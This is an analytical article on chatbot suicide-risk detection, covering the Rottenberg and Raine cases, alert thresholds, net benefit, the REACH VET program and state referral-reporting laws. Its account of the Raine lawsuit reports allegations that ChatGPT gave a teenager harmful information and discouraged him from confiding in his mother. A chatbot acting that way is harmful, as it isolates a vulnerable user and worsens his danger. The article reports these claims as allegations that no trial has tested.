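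An alert to a friend or parent can lead indirectly to involuntary hospitalization. Friends and relatives made nearly half of the referrals in the study. County officials approved 84% of calls asking for an evaluation, and most evaluations ended in a hold. If calls from relatives who had received an alert had the same outcomes, about two in three would lead to involuntary hospitalization in that county. A more sensitive alert system is also likely to add less clear cases, the group for whom the study found harm.

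### Sophie Rottenberg

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because no one receives an alert that they could report as mistaken. Most of what the public knows about missed cases comes from families who read the conversations after a death.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Her family learned this months later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop and found a conversation nearly 1,800 pages long.

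ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but it's unclear whether she ever contacted it. Some tests would count the recommendation as a success because it gave her a crisis resource. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a trained human, which these tools don't provide. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others.

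Axios notes that ChatGPT did not report the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do. The comparison is fair, but a therapist can report only what a patient reveals, and Rottenberg's own therapist did not know about the danger. Rottenberg may have confided in ChatGPT partly because it wouldn't tell anyone. If so, an alert system could have saved her or led her to confide in nobody, and there is no way to find out which.

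Trusted Contact didn't exist when she died. It would have helped only if she had signed up before or during the worst weeks, and she was hiding her state from everyone she might have chosen as her contact.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their case differs from Rottenberg's because they allege that OpenAI's own software detected the crisis but triggered no action.

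In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and other problems. They give these figures for Adam's conversations:

| Alleged record | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages a week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
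| Flagged messages a week, April 2025 | more than 20 |

According to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation, even though OpenAI could end dangerous conversations and send messages to human reviewers. His parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. No trial has tested these claims.

If the figures are right, the main failure came after detection. A more sensitive detector doesn't help if no flag, however high its score, reaches a person. The complaint also describes a failure of detection. The last image he uploaded, which was directly related to his plans, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. Someone who knew what he had written over the previous months would have understood the image at once, which is a good argument for judging whole conversations instead of single messages.

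In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the teenager's death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025), and that he had told it people ignored his cries for help.

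The 100 referrals and the 377 flags are compatible, and both sides may be describing the same months accurately, because a chatbot can recommend help repeatedly while its maker tells nobody. If he did tell ChatGPT that the people around him weren't listening, another suggestion to talk to them was unlikely to do much. An alert might not have worked either, but it would not have depended on him to start the conversation.

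On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It launched the alerts to parents about a month later. Earlier alerts might have reached the parents if their son had agreed to link his account to theirs.

The case is still at an early stage, and the litigation could last for years. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including Raine's, be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers for the families expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves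 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

### What a single case can show

If the allegations in Raine's case are true, hundreds of flags piled up without anyone acting on them. That is enough reason for a company to fix the problem, but one case can't establish how often it happens. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people were in a similar crisis. It also requires a count of failures, which lawsuits can't provide because 50 lawsuits could result from 50 failures or 50,000.

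Lawsuits undercount failures because a family has to find the conversations and then decide to sue. In Rottenberg's case, finding them took months, and her parents chose not to sue. People whom a chatbot persuaded to get help also go uncounted, since they have no reason to go to court and seldom make the news.

A death after a conversation with a chatbot also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in early 2026 died by suicide at the general population's rate of about 0.01% a year, there would be about 90,000 deaths a year among them, or some 250 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some would have mentioned their thoughts to it beforehand. A small harmful effect or a small protective one would be invisible in that total, and it would take more than a list of tragic cases to tell them apart. (This doesn't settle whether ChatGPT contributed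 to Raine's death, which depends on the details of his case.)

The 377 flagged messages all came from Raine, who died, so they don't show how many living users have similar records. Most people with such a record will probably survive, as do most people whom clinical predictions identify as at risk of suicide. But an alert about Raine would have been correct whatever happened later, because by his parents' account he had told ChatGPT that he was suicidal and had already made attempts.

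Stories about false alarms have the same limitation. The case of the girl who spent a night in jail over a joke shows how badly an alert can go wrong, but not how many alerts end that way. Lawrence's records are more useful because they cover every alert over ten months, including those too ordinary to make the news, but they leave out the students Gaggle missed. OpenAI could publish the same kind of count for Trusted Contact, along with an estimate of missed cases from a sample of unflagged conversations, without revealing anything about individual users.

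## Choosing when to act on a warning

A company that detects a possible crisis has to decide how sure it needs to be before acting, which depends on the action it plans to take. Asking a user whether they are safe does little harm if they are fine, but sending police to the home of someone who was quoting a song lyric can do a lot.

### The action rule

Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of being true. Compared with doing nothing, acting on a true case brings a benefit *B* and acting on a false one does harm *H*. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when

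pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which acting is as good as doing nothing. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so any unit will do. The next table sets the harm of one needless question to 1, and the other values are invented.

| Action | Harm if false (H) | Benefit if true (B) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hotline number to a full answer | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
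| Ask a gentle question in the chat | 1 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Alert a friend the user has chosen | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Call the police | 300 | 200 | 60% |

In the earlier example of a million messages, a detector flagged 475 true cases and 9,995 false ones, a PPV of 4.5%. We assume from here on that each message comes from a different person. With the values in the table, asking everyone flagged a gentle question would help overall, but calling the police about all of them would do far more harm than good.

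B is much smaller than the value of a life, because most people in crisis would survive without a visit. Suppose 1.6% of the true cases would die by suicide within a year, which is the rate after a suicide attempt, and a police visit prevented a quarter of those deaths. Police would make about 5,500 visits to prevent one death. About 5,260 of them would be to people who weren't in crisis, and some of those visits would end badly. B could even be negative if the action harms the people it is meant to help, and then no probability of a crisis would be high enough to justify it. Emanuel and colleagues found that involuntary hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose among patients whose cases were borderline.

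Doctors use the same rule. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a break-even probability of 10% and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. More effective treatments lower the break-even probability. If a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients, and that side effect is as bad as a heart attack, a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks is worth giving to people with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevents 20%, a 5% risk is enough.

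A strong action also has to be better than the milder ones, not just better than doing nothing. If a company can take only one of the actions in the table, alerting a friend does more good than asking a question only when *p* is above 23%, and calling the police does more good than alerting a friend only when *p* is above 87%.

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and a detector's raw scores may not be. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing a model's predictions by ten would leave its AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might skip the biopsy. A chatbot company can find out what its scores mean by having clinicians read a sample of conversations at each score level.

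### Net benefit

*Net benefit* scores a detector by subtracting its false alarms from its true cases, after weighting each false alarm by the harm it does:

net benefit = true cases flagged − false alarms × (H ÷ B)

Vickers and colleagues also divide the score by the number of people screened, but this doesn't change which detector is better. Without that division, a score of 300 is equivalent to finding 300 true cases with no false alarms, and doing nothing scores zero.

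The next table applies this to one detector at three thresholds. A million messages contain 500 true cases, and raising the threshold reduces both the true cases the detector flags and the false alarms. The last four columns give the net benefit of taking each action for every flag.

| Threshold | True cases | False alarms | Hotline number | Question | Alert to friend | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
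| Low | 475 | 9,995 | 425 | 142 | −2,024 | −14,518 |
| Middle | 400 | 1,000 | 395 | 367 | 150 | −1,100 |
| High | 250 | 100 | 250 | 247 | 225 | 100 |

The low threshold is best for giving hotline numbers, the middle one for asking questions, and the high one for sending alerts and calling the police. If a company uses a single threshold for all four actions, it will be the wrong threshold for at least some of them.

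The gentle question does better at the middle threshold than at the low one, even though the PPV at the low threshold is 4.5% and the question needs only 3.2% to break even. The 4.5% is an average over all flags. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 75 true cases and about 9,000 false alarms, so only 0.8% of the extra flags are true. The company should lower its threshold only until its least certain flags reach the break-even probability.

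A detector may not be needed if the action is harmless enough. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* examined people taking medicines such as methadone for opioid dependence. For break-even probabilities up to 0.06%, screening everyone for risk was about as good as using a model to choose whom to screen, but above that the model was better. In the table's example, however, adding a hotline number to all million replies would score about −4,500, so even that mild action is worth limiting.

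Nobody has measured H and B for chatbot alerts, which is the obvious weakness of net benefit. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing detectors across the whole range of values a reasonable person might choose. A company could also ask users how many mistaken alerts they would accept for one that reached a friend in time. The formula also leaves out the burden of running the detector, unless someone subtracts it separately. For private chats, that burden includes having software read everyone's messages.

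### Adding a reviewer

Adding a second stage, like the human review in OpenAI's Trusted Contact, can make a stronger action worthwhile.

Suppose reviewers read all 10,470 conversations flagged at the low threshold and forward 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| | True cases | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| After the reviewers | about 428 | about 500 | 46% |

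The reviewers dismiss about 9,500 false alarms, but they also dismiss the alerts for 47 people who were in crisis. The detector had already missed 25, so the two steps together miss 72 of the 500 people in crisis.

For alerts to friends, that tradeoff is worthwhile because the net benefit rises from −2,024 to about 303, more than the 225 from using the high threshold without reviewers. For police calls, 46% is still too low. For hotline numbers, the net benefit is 425 with or without the review, so the review would only cause a delay.

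These results depend heavily on the 5% figure. If the reviewers passed on 20% of the false cases, about 2,000 would remain and the PPV would be only 18%, too low for an alert to a friend. That could easily happen, because the only harmless conversations the reviewers see are those the software wrongly flagged. They would also read about 21 false cases for every true one, which makes it hard to stay alert. The company could check their accuracy by slipping in conversations that clinicians have already labeled.

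Sending reviewers fewer conversations may help. At five minutes per conversation, 10,470 flags take about 870 hours to review. The middle threshold produces 1,400 flags, which take about 117 hours. If the reviewers were just as accurate on these, they would forward 360 true cases and 50 false ones, a PPV of 88%. The net benefit for alerts would rise to about 348, even though more people in crisis would get no alert. In practice, the reviewers would probably be less accurate, since the remaining false cases would be those that look most like real crises.

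A gentle question can also work as a second stage because the answer is evidence. If 60% of the 475 people in crisis said they were thinking of suicide, and 1% of the others seemed to say so, the company would have 285 true cases and 100 false ones, so 74% would be true. But the other 190 people in crisis would have said no or not answered, so a "no" shouldn't rule out a crisis.

### How accurate a prediction has to be to pay for itself

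In *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate a risk model must be for it to be cost-effective to offer help to the people it flags. They modeled US adults who have a primary care doctor, and counted help as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year of life in full health.

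| | Follow-up contact | Cognitive behavioral therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person per year | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |

Follow-up contact could be worth its cost even if only about one in 1,400 flagged people would die by suicide, a PPV of 0.07%. A PPV of 1%, which critics of prediction models often treat as a sign of failure, is 14 times the minimum for follow-up contact and five times the minimum for therapy. Therapy costs 11 times as much as follow-up contact, but its minimum PPV is only two to three times as high, partly because it prevents about three times as many attempts.

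Ross and colleagues conclude that several existing models are accurate enough to justify trials in health systems. The effect on suicide would be modest, though. If a model had a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, follow-up contact would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year, and therapy would lower it to 13.7. The sensitivity required for follow-up contact is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 7% to 37%.

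Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe an evaluation of OxMIS, a model that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. According to the evaluation, giving extra care to patients with a risk of at least 1% could lower costs in England and slightly improve patients' health.

These low thresholds apply to phone calls and therapy, which people can refuse. The model's listed inputs are suicide rates, the costs of suicide, and the costs and effects of the two treatments, so a false alarm appears to count mainly as wasted money. Alerting a parent can do harm that isn't counted in a health budget, so the model's results can't justify an alert at a PPV of 0.8%.

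### The veterans' program REACH VET

It is hard to test whether acting on a prediction helps. The largest attempt is the US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET program, which has run nationally since 2017. Each month, a model estimates patients' suicide risk from their records and flags those in the top 0.1% at each facility. These patients' clinicians then review their care, contact them and offer help such as a safety plan.

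In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared patients' records from the six months before and after the model flagged them. Patients tend to enter the flagged group at their worst, and many would improve without the program, so the researchers subtracted the change among patients just below the cutoff. They then subtracted the result of the same comparison for 2014 and 2015, before the program began.

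Flagged patients kept more appointments, were more likely to get a new safety plan, and had about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 people than expected. The probability of a recorded suicide attempt fell 2 percentage points more than expected before adjusting for age and sex, and 5 points more after. It's odd that such a simple adjustment more than doubled the effect, so the effect's true size is uncertain.

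The evaluation found no effect on suicide deaths. In the six months after being flagged, 84 of 30,288 patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the equivalent group before the program. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that detecting a 10% fall would have required about 430,000 observations, nearly three times as many as they had.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), a larger follow-up, also found no effect on suicide deaths after 6, 12 or 24 months. At 24 months, the estimated risk was 8% lower with the program, with a margin of error from 32% lower to 24% higher. At 12 months, it was 25% higher, with a margin from 6% lower to 67% higher. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients.

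The program may prevent attempts but few deaths. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt, so the same help may not work as well for them. If so, a calculation that assumes an equal effect on attempts and deaths would overestimate B.

The program also reaches few of the people who die. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths and had a PPV of 0.05%. The miss rate follows mostly from the choice of threshold. Early work on the model found that the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate, and a group that small with 30 times the risk would still contain only about 3% of the deaths. (The PPV looks much lower than the 0.28% in the first evaluation, but the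 two would agree if it covered about one month instead of six.)

### Alerts that interrupt doctors

A correct warning helps only if the person who gets it responds. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of warning doctors in a randomized trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, not all of which screen patients for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model estimated their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the doctor got either a pop-up alert or a passive note in the patient's summary panel. Doctors got one of these warnings at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%).

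| | Pop-up alert | Passive note |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Doctor decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, doctors in the same clinics recorded assessments at 8% of comparable visits, so the pop-up seems to have nearly tripled the rate, while the passive note did not help. Even with the pop-up, doctors decided against an assessment in most cases, and about half of those who decided to do one left no record of it.

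The trial doesn't show whether the alerts prevented any harm. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric hospital stays in either group in the 30 days after a visit.

The lack of recorded attempts also casts doubt on the 2% threshold. The patients' average predicted risk was about 3.3%, so if the predictions had been accurate, about 19 of the 561 would have attempted suicide. By the rule of three, no attempts among 561 people suggests a true risk below about 0.5%. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, for example if another hospital treated the patient, but it would be surprising if all 19 had. The model's risk estimates were probably much too high for these clinics. Asking about suicidal thoughts may still be worthwhile at a risk of 0.5%, but doctors should know they are acting on a risk that low.

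Pop-ups also cause *alert fatigue*, in which people start to ignore warnings because they see too many. The 71 clinicians in the trial saw 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each, so the trial can't show what would happen if they saw four a day.

### How a threshold changes public figures

In the example with three thresholds, the company could report 10,470, 1,400 or 350 signs of crisis in the same million messages. By switching from the low threshold to the high one, it could announce a 97% fall in detected crises without helping anyone. It could also truthfully say that its detector catches 95% of crises or that 71% of its flags are correct, but not both at the same threshold.

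The audit of the Ash chatbot shows the same effect in real data. The looser September rule flagged 5.8% of that month's conversations, but the stricter December rule would have flagged only 2.6% of them. Anyone comparing such figures over time needs to know whether the threshold changed.

A threshold based on rank doesn't respond to changes in overall risk. REACH VET flags the riskiest 0.1% of patients, so it would flag about the same number each month even if every patient's risk doubled. The number of flags shows how much work the program creates for staff, but not how many veterans are in danger.

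### Laws that require a count of referrals

Several US states now require chatbot companies to publish how often they refer users to crisis services. The first such law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, that this definition may include general-purpose assistants. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) contain similar requirements.

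| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| How companies must detect or measure risk | "Evidence-based methods" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods" |
| Eating disorders included explicitly | No | No | Yes |
| Where the yearly number of referrals appears | In a report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | In a public report by December 31 | On the company's website and in its app |

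All three states also make companies publish their protocols for handling suicidal users. None of the laws sets a minimum sensitivity or PPV, or requires companies to report either. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, all requiring a protocol for referring users to crisis help.

The number of referrals adds together two very different things:

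referrals = people in crisis who got one + people who didn't need one

It leaves out people in crisis who got none. The next table shows two imaginary companies that would report the same number.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 500 | 5,000 |
| Referrals reported | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Referrals to people in crisis | 400 | 1,390 |
| Needless referrals | 1,000 | 10 |
| People in crisis who got none | 100 | 3,610 |

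Company A over-flags and Company B misses 72% of the people who need help, but their public reports would look identical. An increase in the reported figure from one year to the next could come from more users, more crises, a lower threshold or a model that writes more.

The table also assumes one referral per person, but California's law counts notifications. OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, a teenager, more than 100 referrals. If each had been a notification under the law, he alone would have added more than 100 to the total.

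According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of California's bill would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Independent auditors would have checked the systems regularly, and companies would have published summaries of the findings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A count of detections has the same flaw as a count of referrals, but auditors could have estimated both false alarms and missed cases.

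The final law dropped the audits and both counts. Under the law, the yearly report "shall include only the information listed", so a company that measured its false alarms would have to publish the results elsewhere.

A newer California law, named after Raine, could directly affect thresholds. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The law requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, and companies that fail to act could be liable.

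A company deciding how certain to be before sending an alert may weigh the consequences for itself instead of those for the family. If a missed case can lead to a lawsuit and a needless alert usually leads to a complaint at worst, the company's break-even probability could be well below the 20% in the example. It would then send many alerts that do families more harm than good.
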